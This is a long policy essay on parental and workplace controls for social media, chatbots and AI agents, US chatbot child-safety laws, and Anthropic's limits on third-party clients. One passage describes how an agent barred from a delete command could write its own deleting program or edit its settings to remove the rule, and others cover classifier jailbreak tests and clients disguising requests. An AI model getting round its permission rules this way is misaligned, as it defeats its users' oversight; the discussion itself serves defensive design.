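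An independent firm would audit each company every year. The FTC would review the full report and publish a summary, and it could refuse, suspend or permanently cancel a company's registration. The company could appeal, and it would usually have 45 days to correct a problem an audit found. If the public faced a continuing risk, the FTC could suspend the registration in the meantime.

The scheme resembles Part 68 registration in that a public agency, not the network's owner, grants approval. But Part 68 required equipment to meet numerical limits, while the FTC would mainly judge a company's data practices and would not set a maximum rate of false alarms or missed dangers. Part 68 did not guarantee that a telephone worked well either, but a bad telephone mostly inconvenienced its owner, while a false alarm about drugs or violence can get a child into trouble.

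Platforms would also have less power to cut off something dangerous than telephone companies had, because the bill does not list a platform's own finding of danger among the reasons to end access. They could complain to the FTC. They would also have to protect the transferred data from unauthorised access, which might justify cutting off a company that was leaking messages, but the bill leaves this unclear. In return, platforms that complied in good faith would not have to pay damages for handing over the data.

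### Chatbots and the House package

The Senate bill does not mention AI chatbots, and most chatbots fall outside it because they do not let children share material with strangers. A service that added such a feature could qualify, and its provider would then have 30 days to open an API. It is less clear whether the bill applies to a chatbot built into a covered social network. The bill covers content sent to a child through the child's account on the network, which could include the chatbot's replies.

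The children's safety package that the House passed on June 29, 2026, by 267 votes to 117, does not include Sammy's Law. The bill is missing from the official list of short titles for the U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026) and from the account of every measure in the package by Bernard (2026), *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*. The package does include rules for chatbot providers, such as a requirement to tell minors that they are not talking to a person, but those rules do not open the services to outside software.

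Sammy's Law had gone to the full House separately. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Full Committee Markup Recap*, the committee approved it by 36 votes to 16 in March, a wider margin than the 28 to 24 for an earlier version of the package. *Britt pushes bipartisan Sammy's Law to give parents new online safety tools* (Knowles, 2026) reported that Britt was still promoting the Senate version on July 22. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* that August listed bills on children's safety, chatbots and AI toys, but not the Senate version of Sammy's Law.

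The two bills also differ in what they would let states do. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) concludes that states might still be able to give parents more controls than the House package requires. Sammy's Law would bar states from imposing their own version of its API requirement. This would affect similar proposals, such as those introduced in Texas and Illinois.

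### Whether the law would protect children

The sponsors base their case on families who learned of a danger too late. Sammy Chapman was 16 when a drug dealer contacted him through social media and sold him drugs containing a fatal dose of fentanyl. In *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Jon Husted, Mark Warner Lead Bill* (Office of Senator Katie Britt, 2026), Sammy's father says the law would have saved his son, and Britt says it probably would have. The announcement also describes James Woods, a 17-year-old who killed himself after someone used an explicit image to extort money from him.

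These cases show why parents want warnings, but the Senate bill would have helped less than its supporters suggest. Sammy's parents could not have appointed a safety company for a 16-year-old, so he would have had to do it himself. The bill would not have covered James, because it stops at age 17. The software would also have had to detect the messages in time. The Organization for Social Media Safety, which supports the bill, says its work with families and schools shows that such software saves lives, but the announcement gives no figures.

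Gardner and Inserra, writing for the Cato Institute, like the idea of letting families choose their own tools but object to how the bill would do it. They worry partly that haste would weaken security. The House version they discussed gave platforms 30 days after the FTC issued guidance, so the Senate version's 180 days partly addresses this concern. They also cite an estimate that the average API breach leaks at least ten times as much data as the average security breach. The estimate covers the size of breaches, not how often they happen, but it is still a reason to limit what each safety company can hold. The five-day deletion rule does this for messages that raise no alarm.

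The bill does less for the people who write to the child. Some platforms encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. The bill would let those platforms keep their encryption but require them to provide a way to add the safety company as a recipient. The company could then read messages that remain unreadable to the platform. Nobody would have to tell the child's friends that the company was receiving their messages. The FCC dealt with a similar problem in 1947 by requiring a warning tone on recorded calls, and a notice in the chat window could serve the same purpose.

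Gardner and Inserra also expect safety companies to report too much to the police. The bill would let a company disclose data to anyone able to prevent a serious and imminent threat. They predict that companies would fear being sued for staying silent, so they would report jokes and dark humour as threats. Gardner and Inserra would allow these disclosures only to parents, because parents know the child. That would reduce mistaken reports to the police, but it would fail a child whose parent is the danger. The bill could instead make parents the usual recipients, with an exception for suspected abuse.

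They also warn that officials could get encrypted messages from safety companies by using administrative subpoenas, which do not need a judge's approval. The Senate text refers to court orders, warrants, and subpoenas from judges or grand juries, but a separate clause permits any disclosure the law requires, so the protection may be incomplete.

Gardner and Inserra's last objection is that registration and yearly audits would cost too much for new companies. Established sellers such as Bark could spread the cost over many customers, and families might end up with little choice. That risk is greater because the FTC decides who may enter the market. Gardner and Inserra also fear that the FTC could press companies to look for particular political views, although a company refused registration could appeal. Lower fees or shared audits could help small companies, but dropping the audits would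 leave families to rely on written assurances like those Facebook accepted after Kogan passed on its users' data.

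## Filters and monitors on chatbots and agents, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and offered no parental controls for almost three years. In the meantime, companies that sell safety software put their products where they could work without OpenAI's help, mostly on the child's phone or the family's network. Organisations that paid for access to the models had better options, because they could write their own software around them. Each attachment point exposes a different part of the conversation, and the provider has much more power over some attachment points than others.

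### On the device

The monitoring app LivingRoom takes periodic screenshots on a child's iPhone or iPad and shows them to the parent. Tech Lockdown, which sells blocking and monitoring tools, recommends it in *Set up effective parental controls for ChatGPT on a child's iPhone*. LivingRoom works with any chatbot, including the many "wrapper" apps that pass questions to another company's model under their own name. OpenAI's parental controls don't cover those apps.

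Screenshots miss whatever appears between them, and they don't record speech, so much of a voice conversation could go unrecorded. The child can also use a friend's phone. Tech Lockdown's claim that this is the only method in its guide that withstands every workaround is therefore too strong. BrightCanary's keyboard scans what the child types but not the chatbot's answers, which may be what the parent most needs to see.

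Neither tool stops a conversation. A parent who wants to do that can block the ChatGPT app or website in the iPhone's Screen Time settings, and can use Apple's Ask to Buy feature to approve each new app before it installs. These off-switches apply to a whole product, so they cannot block a dangerous question while allowing one about homework.

OpenAI does not have to cooperate with any of this and could do little to stop it. On some phones an app can make its screen appear blank in screenshots, as banking apps often do, but an app limit would still work. Apple has more power because it decides what a monitoring app may do on an iPhone, so a family that avoids relying on the AI provider may still have to rely on the phone's manufacturer.

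### In the browser

A browser extension is a small program that someone adds to a web browser. It can read both sides of a conversation as text, hide a reply, or block a message before it is sent. For example, an extension could detect a bank card number in the message box and block the message, whereas a screenshot would only show the parent the number after it was sent.

The extension works only in the browser where someone installed it, so it doesn't cover the provider's phone app. It also has to find the messages in the page's code, so the provider can accidentally break it by redesigning the page.

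The arrangement works without the provider's help, but the provider can end it more easily than it can end a screenshot app. The provider could deliberately change the page, suspend the account, or threaten to sue, as Facebook did with the first Unfollow Everything.

### On the network

The simplest network filter blocks sites by name. Before a phone can open a website, it has to look up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). A DNS filter does not return the address if the parent has blocked the site. Tech Lockdown suggests blocking every AI service by default and allowing only ChatGPT, so that a wrapper app can't connect even if the child manages to install it. The same filter can block a pornographic site that a chatbot links to, which a search engine's safety filter would not do.

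A DNS filter works only on the name of the site, so it cannot filter the conversation. When a chatbot is built into a service that the family already allows, as My AI is in Snapchat, blocking the chatbot could mean blocking the whole service.

To read the conversation, the network's operator needs an inspecting proxy, a computer that decrypts traffic, examines it, and encrypts it again before sending it on. Whoever manages the device must first set it to trust the proxy. Employers sometimes do this on work computers to catch confidential documents being sent out. The proxy can block or record the full text of a conversation, but it also handles passwords and all other traffic sent through it, so an intruder could get far more than chatbot messages. When a device leaves the office or home network, its traffic no longer passes through the proxy unless its settings send all traffic back that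 way.

A provider cannot prevent someone from blocking its address, but it can defeat an inspecting proxy by writing its app to accept only the provider's own encryption certificate. App makers have a good reason to do this, since a criminal intercepting the traffic would use the same technique as an employer, and the app cannot distinguish between them.

### At an API gateway

A deployer that uses a model through an API can route messages between its users and the provider through its own server, called a gateway. A classifier, usually a smaller model trained to recognise particular content, scores each user's message, and the gateway blocks the message if the score passes a threshold. The gateway can screen the model's answer in the same way before the user sees it. Answers normally appear a few words at a time, so the deployer must either make the user wait for the complete answer or risk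 cutting it off halfway.

The gateway is the most precise of the filters. The deployer chooses the classifier, sets the threshold, keeps the log and can change any of them overnight. But the gateway covers only traffic that goes through it, so an employee can avoid it by using a private chatbot account on his own phone. A user can also get a request past the classifier by disguising it in a way the classifier has not learned to detect.

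The provider has already cooperated by selling API access, and it can end the control by closing the account. A parent has no API account to filter. A family could buy API access and build its own chat program, but it would then lose the ChatGPT app and OpenAI's parental controls for it.

### In an agent's client

When an agent's model proposes to delete a file or run a command, a client program carries out the action, so the client is a natural place for a control. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, offers two kinds of control. Permission rules list the actions that the client should allow, refuse or ask the user about. Hooks are the user's own programs, which the client runs at set moments, such as just before an action. A hook receives the details of the proposed action and can refuse it, record it or pass it to another monitor.

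These controls are valuable because they can act before an action is complete. A hook can require approval before money leaves the account, while a screenshot of a completed purchase is of limited use. However, a rule usually applies to the form of an action rather than its effect. If a company forbids the command that deletes files, the agent may still write a short program that deletes them and run it under a rule that allows testing. An agent that can edit its own settings file may also be able to remove the rule. A careful company would therefore keep the settings out of the agent's reach and limit which files it can open.

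A hook on the user's laptop also misses anything the agent does on other computers, such as using a browser on the provider's machines. Users depend on the provider to offer hooks, and it can remove them in an update. A user can avoid that risk by choosing an independent client, but only while the provider lets that client connect.

### Whether the terms of service forbid these controls

OpenAI's bans on automatic extraction and account sharing, and Anthropic's ban on automated access, are the clauses most likely to affect an outside control. OpenAI also prohibits interfering with the service and its protective measures. These clauses are useful against people who copy a model's answers in bulk or run accounts with software, and neither company wrote them with parents in mind.

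Blocking ChatGPT on the family's network breaks none of these rules, because the block doesn't interact with the service. An extension that hides certain replies in the user's own browser probably complies too, as long as it doesn't send messages or copy the replies anywhere. A program that signs in to the child's account and downloads the conversations clearly breaks the rules.

The screenshot app is an intermediate case. It copies output automatically, so a literal reader could call it extraction, though OpenAI would struggle to justify barring a parent from seeing the screen of a phone the parent owns. An extension that sends each reply to a safety company is more open to that objection, because it collects text from inside the account.

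These clauses restrict monitors more than filters, because a filter can act immediately and keep nothing, while a monitor has to copy something to report it. They apply even when the copying harms no one, much as AT&T's 1957 tariff ruled out every device with an electrical connection, harmless or not. API gateways and hooks avoid the problem because they use access that the provider sells or supplies.

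### What OpenAI gives parents

The first version of OpenAI's parental controls, in September 2025, included the quiet hours and content settings that parents still have. It also let parents turn off ChatGPT's memory and keep their teenager's conversations out of model training. If reviewers found signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacted the parent by email, text message and phone alert. OpenAI warned that people could get round its safeguards and that it would sometimes raise a false alarm, which it preferred to staying silent.

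OpenAI expanded the alerts in July 2026, when it began telling parents if it had banned a linked teenager's account for violent activity. It said it did not intend these notices to cover fiction, gaming, discussion of the news or general anger. In August it launched a separate version of the chatbot, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI automatically puts users into this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. It also added alerts about eating disorders, and hours during which ChatGPT guides the teenager through schoolwork step by step.

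Automatic placement partly closes a gap that Tech Lockdown complains about. The parent's settings apply only to the linked account, so a teenager can escape them by signing out or opening another account. If OpenAI correctly estimates the user's age on the new account, its standard protections for teenagers still apply, but the parent's quiet hours and alerts do not.

By late October 2026, parents could also control some of what ChatGPT does as an agent. ChatGPT Work, the part of the service that carries out tasks, can run code and visit websites. OpenAI lets parents turn off the agent's built-in browser and, separately, internet access for the code it runs. Both are on by default. Turning off the code's internet access leaves search, plugins and the browser working, so a parent who finds only one of the switches may wrongly believe the agent is offline.

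Other defaults favour use over restriction. Quiet hours are off, and OpenAI may use a teenager's conversations to improve its models until the parent opts out. Alerts about disordered eating cover ordinary chats but not ChatGPT Work or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

Parents get no list of topics, no count of messages and no record of how long the teenager spent online. They learn about a problem only when OpenAI considers it serious. This limit on surveillance is defensible, but it means that parents who get no alert cannot tell whether the teenager is fine or the software missed something.

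### What business customers get

An organisation with ChatGPT Enterprise can obtain the conversations and usage logs that OpenAI withholds from parents. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer large customers a compliance API that lets the customer's own software, or an outside supplier's, collect records of employees' messages and the model's replies. The supplier can then search these records for leaked client data or keep them for a regulator.

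Outside monitoring is therefore technically possible, and both companies sell it in a way they consider safe enough. They know who the customer is and have a contract with it, and the customer is responsible for telling its staff about the monitoring. A parent's relationship with a teenager is different, and a safety company with access to millions of children's conversations would be an attractive target for thieves. Those are reasons for stricter conditions on a children's interface, but they do not show that building one is impossible.

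### How often filters make mistakes

A filter can miss dangerous material or block harmless material. Lowering the threshold for blocking means the filter misses less dangerous material but blocks more harmless material, so a seller who quotes only one error rate has told buyers little about how well the filter works.

Anthropic's researchers have published test results for filters that guard the company's models against requests for help with weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 10,000 prompts written to trick a Claude model. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of ordinary traffic, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

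These results are good, but the problem was easier than the one a parent faces. Instructions for making a nerve agent have recognisable content, whereas a teenager's remark that she wants to disappear might express despair or embarrassment, or quote a song, and its meaning may depend on last week's conversation. The provider also had the advantage of training its filters on its own model's behaviour. For both reasons, an outside company should not use these figures to advertise a monitor for children.

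Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Take an illustrative case, with invented numbers. One conversation in 1,000 is dangerous. The monitor catches 95% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 conversations:

- 100 are dangerous, of which the monitor catches 95 and misses 5.
- 99,900 are harmless, of which it flags 999.

Of the monitor's 1,094 alerts, only 95, or about 8.7%, are correct. The seller could still truthfully advertise that the product catches 95% of dangerous conversations.

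At that rate, a teenager who has ten harmless conversations a day sets off a false alert about every ten days. A parent may react strongly to the first and ignore the tenth. If the false-alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.05%, the monitor would flag only 50 harmless conversations, and about two in three alerts would be right. When a danger is rare, a small drop in the false-alarm rate can therefore help the parent more than catching the last few cases the monitor misses.

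Human review can also reduce false alarms. Suppose reviewers read all 1,094 flagged conversations, dismiss 95% of the false alerts and confirm 90% of the true ones (these percentages are also invented). Parents would then receive about 86 correct alerts and 50 false ones, but the system would miss about 14 dangerous conversations instead of 5, and strangers would have read 999 harmless ones. OpenAI's arrangement involves this kind of trade, since staff read sensitive exchanges so that parents get fewer, more reliable alerts.

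The harm from an error depends on what the control does. When a filter wrongly blocks an answer, the user loses some time, but a monitor that wrongly reports a child may cause an argument at home, and the child may never learn which sentence triggered the report.

### When one person attaches the control and another is watched

An adult who names a Trusted Contact on ChatGPT chooses a control for himself, while parents and employers choose controls for other people, who bear much of the burden.

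Tech Lockdown treats the privacy of a teenager's chats as a defect in OpenAI's controls, complaining that a parent cannot see whether the child is discussing homework, relationships or mental health. LivingRoom removes that limit in every app by taking screenshots, which also capture messages from the child's friends, who have not agreed to be monitored. A parent who wanted warnings about suicide would also see the child's conversations with friends.

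The parents of a nine-year-old may reasonably want that much. It is harder to justify for a sixteen-year-old, who needs more privacy and can more easily find an unmonitored device. Some teenagers ask a chatbot about abuse at home, and a monitor that reports to the abuser could put them in danger. An alert limited to a few serious subjects, with a way to send it to someone other than the parent, would protect more children than a complete transcript.

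Whether to keep a monitor secret is a separate choice from how much it covers. A parent can tell the child about the monitor, just as callers knew about telephone recorders that sounded the FCC's warning tone, though the child may then take sensitive questions elsewhere.

Employers have a stronger claim in one respect, because they own the work account and may have to protect clients' information in it. Employees can usually keep private matters on their own devices. But refusing to be monitored at work may mean giving up the job, so consent means less there than it does between equals. An employee may ask the company's assistant about a pregnancy or a complaint against a manager, perhaps without realising that the manager could obtain the conversation. An employer can protect client data without reading everything, by using a filter that blocks certain documents from leaving and logs only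 what it blocks.

### The chatbot laws of 2025 and 2026

American legislators responded to chatbots mostly by giving providers more duties. California began with SB 243, passed in 2025. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), SB 243 required chatbot platforms to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, to remind minors that they were talking to AI and should take breaks, and to keep sexually explicit material from them. Operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, according to ITIF.

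*Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker kept by the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, lists eleven more laws enacted by ten states in 2026, as of June 23. Most address extreme harms such as suicide or manipulative features such as simulated affection. ITIF gives the example of Colorado, which prohibited using rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep children chatting.

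California then went much further. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported. Its main requirements take effect on July 1, 2027. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets these defaults for users under 18:

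- no memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions;
- no push notifications;
- at most one hour in a continuous session; and
- at most two hours a day across all of the operator's companion chatbots.

Only a parent with a linked account may change them. Parents must also be able to shut off access for a child under 16.

On ChatGPT today, a teenager who unlinks their account from a parent's is freed from quiet hours and the parent's other limits. Under Adam's Law, an unlinked account must keep the default limits, so a teenager whose parent had allowed three hours a day would lose an hour a day by unlinking. A teenager whose parent had set stricter limits than the defaults would still gain, unless the operator prevented unlinking. The law neither requires nor forbids operators to do that.

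Under the text, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm may either notify the parent through a linked account or connect the child directly to a crisis line. This is less strict than Lecher's account, which says operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The operator must tell the child when it notifies the parent, and it has no duty to notify if doing so risks serious harm to the child. If the operator learns that a child has seriously self-harmed or died because of the conversations, it must also notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

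The rule on telling the child serves the same purpose as the FCC's warning tone, but the tone sounded throughout every recorded call. Adam's Law requires a general disclosure to linked teenagers that a parent may be told of a risk, and a specific notice only when the operator sends an alert. This suits a monitor that reports rarely but would not be enough for software that copies every message.

Critics can fairly object to a uniform time limit. ITIF advises legislators not to regulate time and would leave limits to parents, because a feature that harms one child may help another. California's default treats two hours of learning to program the same as two hours with a simulated girlfriend. Parents can adjust the default, which answers much of the objection, but only if they have an account and take the trouble to link it.

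The law does not cover workplace chatbots that an employer provides only to its personnel. A 17-year-old with a part-time job therefore has these protections on a private account but not on a work account, where the employer may read the conversations.

New York's governor signed a chatbot child-safety law the following month (Holt, *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law*, 2026). This is most likely S9051. The legislature had approved that bill by June 5, when Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group that had campaigned for it, praised its passage. The bill differs from California's time limits in that it prohibits operators from offering minors unsafe features, including ones that simulate companionship (Common Sense Media, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, 2026).

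Proposals in Congress mostly follow the same pattern. The package that the House passed in June would require chatbot providers to disclose that the chatbot is AI, offer crisis resources when a minor mentions suicide, and adopt reasonable policies on matters such as sexual exploitation, according to the Congressional Research Service. The SAFE KIDS Act, which two senators introduced that month, would add parental settings, alerts about imminent harm and yearly independent audits, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026). The CHATBOT Act, with its family accounts for children, appears to be the Senate bill listed in FastDemocracy's *S 4407* (2026). That bill would also require a parent's verified consent for teenagers, and its last recorded action was referral to committee on April 28.

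### Whether any of them opens chatbots to outside tools

Adam's Law does not give parents a right to connect outside software. It defines a parental control broadly enough to include "transparency tools", so an operator could choose to offer such a connection, but the operator could also comply with its own tools. The sponsors' summary of the SAFE KIDS Act does not mention outside access either, and none of the categories in Public Citizen's tracker covers it. Sammy's Law would create a right to connect outside software, but mainly for social media.

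Adam's Law gives outsiders a role in three other ways. Independent auditors must be able to see the documents they need, although the operator hires them. The first audits are not due until 2029, and companies with yearly revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. Anyone may report an incident to the operator. The law also preserves a parent's ability to request a child's personal information under California's privacy statute. A parent could give those records to a safety company, but the company would be reviewing past conversations, too late to interrupt a dangerous one.

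A related California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, already requires a phone's operating system or app store to send apps a signal with the user's age bracket through a secure real-time API. Adam's Law lets chatbot operators either determine users' ages under that act or give every user the main protections for children. If an operator uses the signal, a parent can rely on it to identify the user to the chatbot as a child. The operator does not have to send an equivalent signal back to software that the parent has chosen.

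## The dispute over outside clients for AI subscriptions, 2025 to 2026

Whoever chooses an agent's client also chooses many of the controls on the agent, such as its permission prompts, log and stop command. Claude Code users can add rules and hooks, but only of the kinds Anthropic supports. OpenCode, a competing client, is open source, so users can rewrite its permission prompts or have it send its log to another computer. The documentation for *v2026.10.1* (2026) of OpenClaw, a popular client for personal agents, lists "policy as code" and "identity and roles" among the reasons to use it. A company that uses several providers' models has another reason to want an independent client, because it can keep the same rules and log when it changes models.

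A provider that restricts outside clients also restricts the controls built into them. Anthropic restricted outside clients several times in 2025 and 2026, although the dispute was mostly about price and capacity. The programmers who complained wanted to run Claude in their favourite client at the subscription price, and few asked for better ways to supervise it.

### Windsurf loses Claude

The first episode involved Windsurf, a business customer of Anthropic. Windsurf sold a coding agent that ran on other companies' models, including Claude, which it reached through Anthropic's API. By April 2025 it had yearly revenue of about $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for $3 billion. *AI Neutrality*, a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), reports that in early June Anthropic told Windsurf it would cut off most of its access to the Claude 3 models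 within five days.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI."

Windsurf stopped offering Claude to its free users unless they supplied their own API keys, and promoted Google's Gemini instead. VentureBeat reported that Windsurf got Claude back for paying users some weeks later. OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf.

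Anthropic evidently objected to the company that was about to own Windsurf rather than to the client itself, since people could still use Claude in Windsurf with their own keys. VentureBeat describes two later cases of the same kind. In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to the Claude API, and in January 2026 employees of xAI, another competitor, found that Claude no longer worked for them in the coding tool Cursor. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product.

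### From a block on disguised clients to a separate charge

Anthropic sells Claude in two ways. API customers pay for each token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. Subscribers pay a flat monthly price, up to $200 in early 2026, for use up to certain limits. One user quoted in VentureBeat estimated that a subscriber's heavy use of Claude Code could cost more than $1,000 a month at API prices.

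OpenCode and similar clients let people use their Claude subscriptions outside Claude Code. The user signed in with a Claude account, and the client falsely labeled its requests to Anthropic's servers as coming from Claude Code. In January 2026 Anthropic began blocking these requests. Its filters also banned some users' accounts by mistake, and the company said it was reversing those bans.

The disguise was dishonest, but outside clients had no honest way to sign in with a subscription. The developers of Moltis, another outside client, explain that Claude Code signs in with an identification number built into the program, and that Anthropic does not let outside projects register their own numbers. In February Anthropic wrote the restriction into its terms, limiting sign-ins from Free, Pro and Max accounts to Claude Code and the Claude website and apps.

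Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, next announced that from early April, subscriptions would no longer cover use through outside tools such as OpenClaw. Subscribers could still sign in to these tools, but they had to buy extra usage or use an API key. Anthropic offered them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, discounts on extra usage, and refunds, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026).

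In May, Anthropic proposed giving subscribers a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 for outside agents and other automated use, with that use charged at API prices, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* describes. Anthropic paused the plan on June 15. It wrote in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) that "third-party app usage" still counted towards subscribers' ordinary limits.

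That notice is hard to reconcile with what some users saw. In July a programmer who signed in to an outside client called Pi got a warning that its use was "billed per token", according to Invidious Musings' *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026). The June notice may have referred only to apps built with the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for making agents. Either way, a subscriber could not easily tell which price applied.

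Since October 7, some subscriptions have included monthly credit for the API. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 or $200 for the two Max plans, and $20 or $100 for each team member, up to $500 per team. The cheaper Pro plan includes no credit. Outside clients that work with an API key can use the credit. If the credit runs out and the customer hasn't bought more, requests stop until the next month, so an agent could halt in the middle of a task.

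Anthropic still forbids outside developers from offering a Claude sign-in in their own products or sending their users' requests through a subscription, according to its *Legal and compliance*. The company tells them to use API keys.

OpenAI took the opposite course. In January Dax Raad, the creator of OpenCode, said he was working with OpenAI to let Codex subscribers use their plans inside OpenCode. In April OpenAI still supported OpenClaw, whose creator, Peter Steinberger, was by then working at the company. The Decoder doubted that OpenAI could keep its prices if it attracted the same demand.

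### The strain on capacity

Cherny said Anthropic was struggling to keep up with demand and that its subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". A person using a chatbot stops to read and think, but an agent can send requests all night. If the servers are full, one subscriber's agent makes other people wait. That would be a public detriment in the Hush-A-Phone sense, because those people have nothing to do with the agent.

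Anthropic did not publish evidence of such delays when it announced the rule. It cited an "outsized strain" on its systems, and an estimated 135,000 or more copies of OpenClaw were running at the time, according to the Chinese outlet 字母榜's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026). The number of copies doesn't show how busy they were or whether anyone else's service slowed down. The claim is still plausible, since agents use far more computing than conversations.

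Charging by the token would reduce the strain, because people would stop running agents for tasks that were not worth the money. There could still be a shortage at busy times if enough customers were willing to pay. An hourly limit on each account's use would address that more directly, and could apply to any client. Claude subscriptions already had five-hour and weekly limits. The ringer ratings on telephones had shared out ringing current in a similar way.

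Some of the strain also came from how the clients were written. An agent resends much of the same text to the model at each step, and a provider can save computing by caching the processed text. Cherny contributed code that helped OpenClaw use the cache better. Anthropic could have gone further by publishing an efficiency standard and letting any client that met it use a subscription. This would have taken more work than a ban, and clients might have needed retesting after every update, but it would have excluded only the inefficient clients.

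### Faults that Anthropic could not diagnose

In January Thariq Shihipar, who worked on Claude Code, gave a different reason. He said outside clients caused bugs and unusual patterns of use that Anthropic could not properly diagnose. When such a client failed, its users often blamed Claude.

AT&T had made much the same argument about divided responsibility for faults on a telephone line. Faults in an outside client mainly affect the person who chose it and Anthropic, whose staff have to answer the complaints. They could also affect other customers if the disguised requests led Anthropic's engineers to spend days looking in Claude Code for a fault that was really in OpenCode. Shihipar's explanation, as VentureBeat reports it, included no example of this.

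Metered billing does not fix bugs in outside clients. OpenCode has the same faults when its user pays through the API, which Anthropic permits. The diagnosis problem therefore supports requiring clients to identify themselves truthfully, but not charging more for their use. If Anthropic registered outside clients, it could separate their faults from its own, tell users which developer to contact, and block one faulty version without blocking the rest.

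### The price of a subscription

The remaining reason was that Anthropic had not priced its subscriptions for agents that run continuously. A flat price works if light users pay for heavy ones. Suppose 100 subscribers each pay $200 a month, or $20,000 in total (the figures are invented). Ninety cost the provider $100 each to serve and ten cost $1,000 each, so the total cost is $19,000 and the provider makes $1,000. If outside agents turn ten of the light users into heavy ones, the cost rises to $28,000. The provider must then lose money, raise the price to at least $280, or limit heavy use.

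This is a good reason to charge heavy users more, and a separate charge solves the problem completely. It is not evidence that their clients damage the service. Other subscribers suffer only if the provider passes the cost on to them.

The critics replied that Anthropic was really protecting Claude Code. Steinberger accused the company of copying popular features from OpenClaw into its own closed product and then locking out the open-source original. He had an interest in saying so because he worked for Anthropic's main competitor, but he also credited Cherny with softening the change.

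The critics' strongest evidence is that the higher price depended on the client, not on how much computing the customer used. Heavy automated use was also common in Claude Code, where many people took it up around the start of 2026 because of a plugin called Ralph Wiggum. The plugin fed Claude's failures back to it and made it try again until the program passed its tests. A subscriber could run the plugin within the plan's ordinary limits, while someone who used less computing through OpenClaw had to pay extra from April.

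Anthropic had some reason to treat its own client differently. It controls how fast Claude Code sends requests and can quickly correct a version that wastes computing. That might justify a lower price for Claude Code, but the discount should reflect the computing saved. Anthropic did not publish a comparison of the clients' computing use alongside its announcement.

Whatever its motives, Anthropic restricted outside clients less than the Bell System had restricted outside devices before 1968. Bell forbade them at any price, whereas anyone with an ordinary API account could still connect OpenCode or OpenClaw to Claude. The companies that Anthropic cut off altogether, such as OpenAI, were its competitors.

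The higher price still affects subscribers who want to add their own controls. A subscriber who wants to write his own permission prompts can use the hooks in Claude Code at no extra charge. If the hooks don't do what he needs, he has to move to another client and pay API prices, which for a heavy user could be five times the subscription. An occasional user may pay nothing extra, because the October credit could cover all his use.

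### Proposals for a neutrality rule

Asad Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan wrote their January 2026 paper largely in response to the Windsurf episode. They want Congress to bar model providers from discriminating unjustly or unreasonably between customers in similar situations. The rule would cover price, access, speed and quality of service. It would also apply to the provider's own products, so Anthropic could not give Claude Code better service than a competing coding agent without a good reason.

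They took the wording from the section of the Communications Act that forbids telephone companies to discriminate. Their draft also contains some specific prohibitions. A provider could not:

- require customers to buy an unrelated product in order to get the model;
- favour its own products or its partners when computing is scarce;
- charge customers for switching to another model or for using several at once; or
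- use confidential business information from an outside app to compete with it.

Providers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing or slowing service. These published terms would resemble a telephone tariff, except that no regulator would receive them in advance or suspend them. Ramzanali and Rajan leave open which agency would enforce the law.

They would let providers refuse service to foreign adversaries and companies under sanctions, and they intend exceptions for fraud and security risks. But the draft states only that the law does not require a provider to guard against fraud. It should be corrected to state that the law does not stop a provider from doing so.

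In May 2026, Ramzanali and Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, made the case to a wider audience in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, published by the Brookings Institution. They compare models to railways and telephone networks, whose owners had to serve customers without discrimination. They argue that a provider has a conflict of interest when it sells a model to companies that compete with its own apps. They also note that the European Commission had decided not to extend its Digital Markets Act, which restricts large online platforms, to generative AI services.

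The rule would have forbidden the Windsurf cut-off, at least for the reason Kaplan gave. Its effect on the OpenClaw charge is less clear. The draft allows different prices for different kinds of service, so Anthropic could argue that a person typing in Claude Code and an agent running all night are not similar customers. A critic could answer that the agent should be compared with someone running Claude Code all night. The draft doesn't specify who would have to prove whether the customers are similar. It also wouldn't cover Steinberger's complaint about copying, because the features of an open-source program are not confidential.

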